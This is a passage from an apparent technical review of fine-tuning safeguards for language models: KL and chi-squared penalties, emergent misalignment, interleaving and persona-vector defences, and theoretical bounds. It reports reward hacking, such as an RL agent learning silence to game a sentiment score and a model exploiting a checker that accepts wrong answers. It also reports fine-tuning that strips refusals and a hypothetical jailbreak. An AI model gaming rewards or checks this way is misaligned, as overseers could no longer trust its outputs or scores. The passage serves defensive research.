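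*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. It appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping early eliminated it and kept 93% of the task performance on average. Early stopping may not work for every dataset. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that in most cases misalignment grew steadily as the training loss fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice and found no run that learned the advice equally well and was clearly less harmful elsewhere.

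Measured rates also depend on the test. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that they shift substantially when the same outputs are scored with a different judge or threshold. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice and then on good advice. Forty good examples seemed to undo the harm and protect the model against further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once they matched the lengths, bad training made the model harmful again.

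### Five defences

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared defences that a company could build into a fine-tuning service for customers:

- A KL penalty compares the model with $\pi_0$ on each training example.
- A feature penalty (LDIFS) does the same for the model's internal activations.
- Persona-vector steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights don't need to move that way to fit the data. The direction is absent when the model is in use.
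- Inoculation prompting uses the same idea in words, by telling the model during training that it is an evil, malicious assistant.
- Interleaving mixes ordinary helpful examples into the training data. An improved version selects examples that deliberately misaligned models find much less likely than the aligned model does, and leaves out refusals.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, each fine-tuned on four datasets of subtly harmful responses: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. Each dataset had 6,000 examples, 5,400 of them for training. The fine-tuned models then answered 24 general questions (eight questions in three formats), and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as harmful if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

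They also measured the rate of harmful answers within the training domain, where a *high* rate is the goal because it shows that a defence still lets customers teach the model something narrow. The table gives averages over the four datasets, as percentages of responses.

| Defence | Harmful, general (7B) | Harmful, in domain (7B) | Incoherent, general (7B) | Harmful, general (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
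| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 | 30.3 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.1 | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Feature penalty | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 | – |
| Persona vectors | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 | 4.5 |
| Interleaving, 5% random | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 | 5.2 |
| Interleaving, 5% selected | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 | 4.5 |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the general harm in the smaller model and kept its answers coherent, but it also removed almost half of what the model was meant to learn from the data. Selected interleaving removed slightly more of the harm without that loss. Each dataset had only one training run per defence, so differences of about a point mean little. Interleaving 5% selected examples was less effective with the larger model, but raising the share to 50% cut general harm to 0.3%.

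Changing the weight on the KL penalty gives a trade-off curve. For the smaller model and medical advice, the curve was:

| Weight on the KL penalty | Harmful, general | Harmful, medical |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0.8% |

No weight both prevented the spread and left the medical training intact. The trade-off was much milder on insecure code, where a weight of 0.03 cut general harm from 4.0% to 0.5% while barely changing the rate of insecure code.

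The trade-off exists because the penalty applies to the training examples, where the developer wants the model to change. It affects answers to general questions only through the weights that all prompts share. An exact projection would constrain the answers to general questions and leave the medical answers unchanged. If a model gives harmful answers to 26% of general questions, filtering them out changes its distribution of answers to general questions by a KL divergence of only $-\ln 0.74$, or 0.30 nats. But filtering needs a checker that recognizes harmful answers, and the checker must run on every prompt where harm might appear.

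### What the KL penalty does to harmless tasks

Kaczér and colleagues also invented a harmless task that contradicts the model's habits. In OpSwap, the model simplifies arithmetic expressions in which the symbols have new meanings, such as + for multiplication and × for addition. Ordinary SFT brought accuracy on the three altered versions to between 30% and 38%. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training. The penalty did no damage when the symbols kept their usual meanings. None of the other defences prevented the model from learning the altered versions.

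The formula suggests a less severe result than total failure. Suppose the correct answer is a single token to which $\pi_0$ gives a probability of one in a million. If the penalty is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_0)$ with a weight of 0.1, the ideal model would still give that answer about two-thirds of the time. Real answers have several tokens, which strengthens the penalty's effect, and training may also have stalled near its starting point.

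The KL penalty was less of a problem for learning a new language than for learning new arithmetic. On questions in Faroese, which has about 70,000 speakers, SFT raised accuracy from 0% to 41.6%, and SFT with the KL penalty reached 44.6%. $\pi_0$ never produced a correct response on either task, so a developer can't tell from a low starting score whether the penalty will prevent learning. The difference may arise because OpSwap requires the model to override answers it is confident in, while Faroese only requires it to learn something it doesn't know.

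In RL on school mathematics, larger penalty weights led to lower accuracy. A 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty, to 88% with a weight of 0.1 and to 78% with 0.3, but fell to 61% with a weight of 1. Persona vectors, which had looked best in the table above, reduced accuracy to 38% at the strength used in the other experiments. Kaczér and colleagues therefore recommend selected interleaving, which adds about 5% to the cost of training.

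### After the penalty is lifted

The protection may not last once the KL penalty is removed. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Soligo and colleagues that misalignment spreads after only a small amount of further training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues argue that general misalignment is a more stable solution than narrow misalignment and takes a smaller change in the weights. The penalty can hold a model at the narrow solution, but ordinary training on the same data then moves it towards the general one. Anyone who runs another stage of training on such data would have to keep the penalty in place.

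Constraints on a model's internals can fail in a similar way. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) identifies a small set of internal features that control the misaligned behaviour and discourages training from strengthening them. The method reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six domains without harming performance on the target task. The misalignment returned under prolonged fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers.

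*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a KL penalty that weakens during training to stop a model from picking up another model's traits through seemingly unrelated data. The aim is to better balance learning the task with suppressing the trait. Soligo and colleagues' result suggests that such a schedule needs testing well after the penalty has become small.

### Penalizing divergence on separate data

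A developer can leave the training examples unconstrained and apply the KL penalty to a separate set of prompts where behaviour should stay the same. Because this is still a penalty, it doesn't guarantee any rate, but it matches the preservation invariant much better than a penalty on the task itself.

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) tested the KL penalty against six other methods in *Selective Generalization*. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless responses as the separate set. Every method showed a trade-off between misalignment on medical questions and alignment on general ones. The KL penalty and direct preference optimization gave the best combinations, and longer training with the penalty improved its trade-off. Simply mixing the 300 examples into the training data made general alignment slightly worse. Giving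 them more weight improved alignment but weakened the effect of the medical training.

This seems to contradict Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, where interleaving worked with 5% extra data, only about 270 examples. The difference is probably in the data, since Kaczér and colleagues drew on a broad collection of ordinary requests, and Azarbal and colleagues found that mixing worked better with a more diverse safety dataset.

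The two approaches have similar objectives. If the separate responses come from $\pi_0$ itself, training on them minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi_\theta)$ on those prompts, up to sampling noise. An explicit penalty compares whole next-token distributions, so each example provides more information. Kaczér and colleagues interleaved the original model's own responses with the fine-tuning data. At 5% of the data, this reduced the larger model's rate of harmful general answers after training on insecure code from 4.2% to zero, without affecting the insecure code itself. After training on medical advice, however, 11.4% of general answers were still harmful, compared with 35.4% without a defence.

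Azarbal and colleagues' second experiment shows how much depends on the choice of prompts. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors. In some examples, a user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and the assistant confirmed it. The model became better at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers, including false claims about medicine and capital cities. Their separate data were examples of an assistant correcting false claims about capitals. The KL penalty was again promising, as was a penalty on internal representations. A method that removes the part of each update that conflicts with the separate data gave the best combination of mathematical ability and not confirming wrong answers, although results varied a lot across six runs.

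Only examples about greatest common divisors stopped the model from confirming wrong greatest common divisors; examples about capitals did not. The pattern was similar in a toy task, where the researchers taught a model to assign colours to points according to a trigger word, then reversed the colours for words about positive emotions. Accuracy on every other category of words fell to zero. Adding one word from another category to the training data mostly protected only that word. Adding five protected more of their category and helped some other categories. But words for negative emotions, the category closest in meaning to the one being changed, recovered slowly.

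### Penalizing divergence on a few tokens

In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) narrowed the penalty to tokens that matter for refusals. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the version that had no safety training, and picked the 50 tokens whose probability on harmful requests rose most with safety training. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Making these tokens more likely in the version without safety training cut the success rate of harmful requests from 33.5% to 0.5%, while boosting 50 random tokens had no such effect.

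They then fine-tuned the instruct model on 4,500 ordinary examples and 500 harmful ones. The table shows results for sorting news articles by topic as they added the parts of their method one at a time. The last two columns give the share of harmful requests that succeeded on two tests.

| Penalty | Accuracy | StrongREJECT | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 83.7% | 95.0% |
| All tokens | 89.3% | 36.7% | 73.0% |
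| 50 safety tokens only | 88.5% | 25.9% | 69.0% |
| Important tokens weighted more | 89.2% | 18.9% | 51.5% |
| Reference partly ignores the prompt | 88.7% | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| This correction fades after the first tokens | 89.1% | 5.8% | 13.5% |

Narrowing the penalty to 50 tokens helped much less than changing the reference. When a training example contains a harmful request and the start of a harmful answer, the reference model $\pi_0$ may continue the answer instead of refusing. Keeping the new model close to $\pi_0$ at that point preserves the wrong behaviour. Wang and colleagues therefore blend $\pi_0$'s predictions with those it makes without the request in its input.

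The method generally worked across three tasks and four models, though not equally well. On school mathematics, the penalty lowered Qwen's accuracy slightly, from 81.7% to 80.9%, but 29.5% of HarmBench requests still succeeded. When the news data contained no harmful examples, fine-tuning without a penalty raised the share of HarmBench requests that succeeded only from 7% to 8%. Adding the penalty reduced that share to 6% but lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 88.6%.

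This method uses KL divergence, but it is a heuristic. Its target multiplies the reference model's probabilities by importance weights, but the new model's probabilities are left unweighted in the comparison. Even an unchanged model would therefore be penalized, and minimizing the penalty exactly would change the behaviour it is supposed to preserve. For example, if two safety tokens were equally likely and one had twice the weight of the other, the target would be two-thirds and one-third, and the original model would be 0.06 nats away from it.

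Wang and colleagues also tested Safe LoRA, which projects each weight update onto a direction associated with alignment. This geometric projection doesn't guarantee anything about the probabilities of responses. Safe LoRA preserved nearly all of Llama-3.1-8B's safety behaviour when the model was fine-tuned on school mathematics. But when Qwen was fine-tuned to sort news articles, 95% of HarmBench requests succeeded, the same as with no defence.

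### A reference that moves

A fixed reference increasingly hinders training when the best policy is far from $\pi_0$. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a reference that changes with the model. The model being fine-tuned answers a question, and the original model, given both the question and the answer, makes as few corrections as possible. If the corrected answer earns a higher reward, an extra term in the training objective raises its probability. When the original model makes no corrections, this term has no effect.

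Ma and colleagues compared three kinds of RL on Llama-3.2-3B. With an ordinary KL penalty, the reward and the divergence from $\pi_0$ levelled off. With no constraint, the model eventually collapsed into incoherent text. With the moving reference, the reward kept rising while the model moved steadily away from $\pi_0$. In a second experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model. It solved an average of 25.2% of problems on four tests before training, 29.3% after training with DAPO, a standard RL method, and 33.0% after training with DAPO and the moving reference. Adding the moving reference made training take 48% longer.

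This is also a heuristic. The corrected answers depend on the model being trained, so there is no fixed distribution to project or set of policies to project onto. There is also no longer any limit on the total distance from $\pi_0$. Ma and colleagues measured reward and stability rather than safety, and their filter accepts a correction only if it raises the reward. If customers rate discount codes highly, removing the code from the shop assistant's reply would lower the reward, so the filter would reject that correction.

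## Why a small divergence does not guarantee good behaviour

Developers who rely on a KL penalty often reason that the new model must be safe because it is close to a safe reference model. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) formalizes this reasoning in a theorem that gives an upper bound on how far a model's safety score can drift during KL-penalized training on automatically checked rewards. Such a bound can be correct and still allow a lot of harm. It also helps only if the reference model is safe and users' prompts resemble the training prompts.

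### How much a small divergence allows

By the formula for full compliance, a divergence of $\ln(1/p)$ is enough to make a response that had probability $p$ certain. Ten nats is therefore enough for a response that had a probability of 0.000045. Six nats, roughly the target of Khalifa and colleagues' KL-penalized baseline, is enough for one that had a probability of 0.0025.

Smaller divergences can still allow a harmful response to become much more likely. If its probability starts at 0.1%, a divergence of 0.1 nats allows it to reach 3.7%. Pinsker's inequality, which Csiszár used, limits the change in any event's probability to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. To guarantee by this bound that no event's probability changes by more than one percentage point, a developer would have to keep the divergence below 0.0002 nats.

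Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, calculate how far a model can move under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$. If the reward is 0 or 1 and training follows the exact gradient from $\pi_0$, the divergence cannot exceed $(1-p_0)/\beta$, where $p_0$ is the starting average reward. For a model that starts at 60% with $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 4 nats, which is too large for Pinsker's inequality to restrict how much the probability of any behaviour can change.

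A model with an average divergence of 0.1 nats over prompts could have a divergence of 10 nats on 1% of them and zero on the rest. A divergence of 0.05 nats per token also adds up to 10 nats over a 200-token response.

The total divergence after several small steps can also exceed the sum of the divergences at each step. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026), a paper on robot controllers, gives an example in which each training stage shifts the mean of a normal distribution by the same amount. After $K$ stages, the divergence from the original is $K^2$ times that of a single stage. A hundred stages of 0.01 nats each therefore produce a total divergence of 100 nats, so a developer who resets the reference at every stage has no useful limit on the total.

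Whether training produces these worst cases within a small divergence depends on the reward. Training makes rewarded responses more likely, and most rare responses earn no reward. A model that moves ten nats while learning to solve equations is unlikely to have moved that far by learning to insult people. This is a good reason to expect the KL penalty to help, and in several fine-tuning experiments it did. But the shop's customers like discount codes, so training makes the responses that the shop wants to prevent more likely.

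### Limits on the probability ratio

KL leaves so much room because it averages the *logarithm* of the ratio between new and old probabilities. A response that becomes 1,000 times as likely has a log-ratio of only 6.9. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. A ratio limit is stricter still, because it forbids any response from becoming more than $M$ times as likely. For a behaviour $E$ with original probability $p$, these give

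$$q(E) \le \sqrt{p\,(1+\chi^2)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad q(E) \le Mp$$

The chi-squared bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the ratio bound from adding up the responses in $E$.

The filtered model automatically satisfies a ratio limit with $M = 1/s$. Its $1+\chi^2$ is also $1/s$ and its KL divergence is $\ln(1/s)$, so the limits can be compared fairly at the same size. Suppose a behaviour that the rule doesn't mention, such as insulting the customer, had an original probability of 0.01%. The last three columns show how common it could become if the developer knew only that one of these limits held.

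| Starting compliance rate | KL divergence of the filtered model | Same KL limit | Same chi-squared limit | Same ratio limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 nats | 4.4% | 1.1% | 0.0125% |
| 1% | 4.6 nats | 57% | 10% | 1% |

The shop's filtered assistant insults customers at most 0.0125% of the time, while another policy with the same KL divergence could insult them 4.4% of the time. Best-of-$n$ sampling gives a similar guarantee because it cannot make any response more than $n$ times as likely.

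The guarantee is relative to the model the developer filters. If training on customer ratings has made insults 100 times as common in the unconstrained optimum $\pi_r$ as in $\pi_0$, and the shop filters $\pi_r$ instead of $\pi_0$, filtering will not undo that increase.

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use a ratio limit to decide how much of a newly trained policy to deploy. They cap the new policy's probability for each response at $M$ times its probability under a safe policy, then renormalize. To choose $M$, they take responses the safe policy has already produced, check which ones broke the constraint, and reweight them to estimate the violation rate at each value of $M$. They start with a small $M$ and raise it until a cautious version of this estimate exceeds the user's tolerance. They then draw responses from the capped policy by rejection sampling.

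In a test on a synthetic version of biological sequence design, using a small language model, more than 80% of the proposed sequences soon broke the constraint when there was no control. With control, the violation rate followed the chosen tolerance, and a fairly loose tolerance produced slightly better designs, probably because fewer trials were wasted. The guarantee has a small extra term for how much the choice of $M$ depends on individual data points, and it assumes exact weights, which the software approximates. It also holds only on average over prompts and while the mix of prompts stays the same.

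### References that only imitate safe behaviour

Every limit so far measures distance from a reference the developer trusts. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the reference is often only an imitation of people the developer trusts.

Suppose the shop's human staff never reveal the staff code, but a model trained to imitate them reveals it once in 1,000 replies. Training minimizes KL(staff‖model), which is only 0.001 nats here. A fine-tuned model with zero divergence from this imitation would still have an infinite KL(fine-tuned‖staff). A small divergence from the imitation therefore doesn't guarantee a small divergence from the staff, even when KL(staff‖model) is small.

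The main theorem in "RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do" concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then pursues the highest possible reward. Past data cannot distinguish the two, so if the extra instructions take $L$ bits, the altered programs together keep at least $2^{-L}$ of the weight. An RL agent can therefore wait for the event and then follow the reward-seeking policy, with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most $L$ bits.

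The agent's total divergence from the imitator then depends on the length of the extra instructions, not on how long the agent runs. If the instructions are 100 bits long, the divergence is at most about 69 nats over the agent's remaining lifetime. The instructions are short if the reward and the event are simple to describe. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. The complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

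No one can run this ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral-8x7B, a language model from 2023. One copy played a student, and an RL agent that started as another copy played the teacher. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive the student's replies were, and this score was the agent's reward. They built the agent's network so that its divergence over a 256-token conversation could not exceed a set budget, rather than using a penalty.

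With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also replied with silence, which the classifier scored as neutral (0.5 out of 1). The agent used most of its budget on the first few empty replies. Further silence added almost no divergence, because Mixtral assigns high probability to empty replies once a conversation has gone silent. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly all of its budget on the same switch to silence, with partial success. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations 89% of the time over those of the 20-nat agent and 85% of the time over those of the 10-nat agent.

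Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps saying nothing to a polite student in even one in 22,000 real conversations, the rarity that corresponds to 10 nats. If they are right, the agent moved further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. They also found that longer conversations with the same total divergence budget had at least as large a share of empty replies, so a low divergence per token does not ensure good behaviour.

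The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was a simple behaviour, but the theorem also requires near-optimal behaviour in general to be simple, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this. They ran only three agents with the larger budget and four with the smaller one, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

A defender could also object that today's reference models have usually had safety training and that developers can test them directly. Testing works well for common failures, but showing with 95% confidence that a failure has a probability below 0.000045 takes about 66,000 samples with no failures, and those samples must cover the situations that matter.

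A strong penalty also preserves the reference model's faults. *Safety Instincts* (2025), which trains models to resist attacks, reports that they resisted only 93.6% of attacks with a KL weight of 0.01. A weight of 0.0001 raised this to 99.7% but lowered scores by 5.6 points on a reasoning test and 3.7 points on a coding test.

Cohen and colleagues don't recommend abandoning KL. If a developer limits total variation distance instead, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the flawed reward, even when the reference is perfect. They propose changing the reference to a "pessimistic" imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, a policy within a given divergence of this imitator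 is also within that divergence of the people it imitates. However, nobody knows how to build a good approximation of this imitator, and an agent limited to what people might do could also lose some of its ability to outperform them.

### Rare, large errors in the reward

A KL penalty is supposed to protect against a flawed reward by keeping the model where the reward is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this protection can fail completely when the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of very high rewards falls more slowly than any exponential.

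Suppose that under $\pi_0$ the probability of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A policy that raises the probability of rewards above 1,000 to 1% increases the average reward by at least 10 units, with a divergence of about 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to 0.001% increases the average by at least as much, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. A policy can therefore have an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to $\pi_0$. If those extreme rewards are errors, the responses are no better than before. If the reward distribution has a light tail, a limit on the divergence also limits the average reward.

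Kwa and colleagues also found evidence that limiting divergence can work. They sampled tens of thousands of texts, scored them with two open reward models and found no clear sign of heavy tails in the scores. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of its responses would have gained less than 0.03 units of reward at a divergence of more than 13 nats. A pass/fail reward cannot have a heavy tail. Developers can clip other rewards, but clipping teaches a stock-trading agent, for example, to ignore huge losses.

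However, light tails alone do not make a reward safe. Kwa and colleagues' positive result also assumes that the errors are independent of true quality, which they consider unlikely in practice. Even when rewards are bounded between 0 and 1, exponential tilting with $\beta = 0.1$ can make a response up to 22,000 times as likely as it was before.

Replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence reduces this effect. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that the ratio under a chi-squared penalty is at most about the largest reward divided by $\beta$, which is 10 in this example, although the same $\beta$ isn't equally strict under both penalties. The smaller ratio also makes rejection sampling practical. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues for chi-squared when training on a fixed set of preference data, where a policy can drift towards responses that the data barely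 cover.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee about the true reward, which nobody can measure during training. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the training reward and the true one under the original policy, and measure gains in standard deviations. Then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{training gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

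With $\rho = 0.8$ and $\chi^2 = 0.25$, a training gain of 0.5 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25, but a training gain of 0.3 guarantees only that the true reward doesn't fall.

In a chatbot experiment that used a larger reward model's score as the true reward, the original model scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. For agents that act over many steps, penalizing changes in the situations the agent reaches mattered more than the choice between KL and chi-squared. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, slightly smaller insulin doses at each step eventually took patients far outside the healthy range. Neither a KL nor a chi-squared penalty on individual doses improved on the original policy.

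In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that a limit on any of a family of divergences, including $\ln(1+\chi^2)$, also limits the gain from many heavy-tailed rewards. They then made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10, keeping the sign. With a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's ratings of the responses rose and then collapsed, whereas with the other divergences they rose and levelled off. The tails were artificial, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show that real reward models require replacing KL with one of these divergences.

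The chi-squared approach has drawbacks. For an agent, a developer has to train a second network to estimate the divergence. The guarantee also requires the training reward to correlate with the true one, and this correlation is hard to measure. Finally, a strict limit on the divergence limits how much fine-tuning can improve useful skills. If the original model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a limit of $1+\chi^2 = 100$ caps the fine-tuned model's success rate at 1%, whereas the corresponding KL limit of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats would allow 38%.

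Other work changes the reward model or the training method instead. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model not to overrate unfamiliar responses, and reports that a KL penalty then becomes unnecessary. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalizes the size of the reward's gradient, which steers training towards policies whose reward is less sensitive to small changes in their weights. This usually worked better than a KL penalty.

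### Checkers that miss violations

Even an exact projection lets through bad replies that its rule fails to catch. Suppose the shop uses a classifier that catches 95% of replies containing a code and never rejects a harmless reply. The assistant includes a code 20% of the time, so the classifier misses codes in 1% of all replies. It accepts 81% of replies, so 1.2% of the replies customers see contain a code. The figure stays low because the ratio limit prevents any reply from becoming more than $1/0.81$, or 1.23, times as likely.

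Optimizing against the same classifier removes that protection. Suppose the shop trains on the earlier customer ratings, which favour codes, and the classifier blocks every code it recognizes. Replies containing codes that the classifier misses then have the highest reward of those that remain. The ideal policy includes a missed code in 4.3% of replies at $\beta = 0.1$ and in 99.8% at $\beta = 0.01$. Both policies are exact projections of $\pi_r$ onto the classifier's rule.

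Moya and colleagues observed something similar in training. Their model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was correct only in those two digits. They first fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a mixture of correct answers (30%), wrong answers that the checker would accept (30%) and answers that it would reject (40%). After 20 rounds of RL, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. An exact projection of the starting mixture would have kept correct answers as common as wrong answers that the checker accepted, so half of the answers would have been correct.

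The same weights produce both correct and incorrect accepted answers, so an update that makes the correct ones more likely can increase the probability of the incorrect ones by more, although the reward didn't favour them. As these errors become more common, they contribute more to the next update.

The training record provably cannot show which accepted answers are wrong. If someone swapped which accepted answers were correct and which were wrong, every reward and update would stay the same. A KL penalty doesn't help, because it depends only on the model and the reference. It limits how far the share of errors can move, but not whether it rises or falls.

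The remedy is to add new information about which answers are correct. Moya and colleagues audited accepted answers to see whether they were actually correct, then adjusted the updates to make the errors they found less likely. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. Even occasional human review of accepted answers can therefore help a lot, at least on a task where the reviewer makes no mistakes.

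### Prompts outside the training distribution

Even with a correct rule and a safe reference, a small divergence limits unsafe behaviour only in the contexts where the developer measured it. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a safety instruction in its prompt and tested it without one, because users of open models may not include it. They note that a divergence measured in the training context does not limit the rate of unsafe responses in ordinary chat.

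Tests of Qwen3 illustrate how much context matters. Turning on the model's thinking mode raised the share of unsafe answers at all four sizes tested, for example from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter version. The weights were the same in both modes, so a safety measurement in one mode would have been misleading about the other.

A developer can penalize divergence on a broader set of prompts, but in the earlier experiments the protection often extended only to prompts similar to the chosen examples. A checker that runs during generation has an advantage because it examines the response to every prompt, including ones nobody anticipated.

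Filtering can still fail on unusual prompts because the compliance rate $s$ varies. Suppose a jailbreak makes the shop's assistant include a code in 99% of its replies, and the classifier still catches 95% of those replies. It accepts the 1% of replies that are harmless and the 4.95% whose codes it misses, so with rejection sampling, 83% of the replies customers receive contain a code.

The shop could instead send a fixed refusal whenever the first draft fails the check. Customers would then receive a code 4.95% of the time. This policy is safer than the filtered one but diverges more from the original model, because it also always passes the classifier and the filtered policy is, by the definition of the projection, the closest policy that does.
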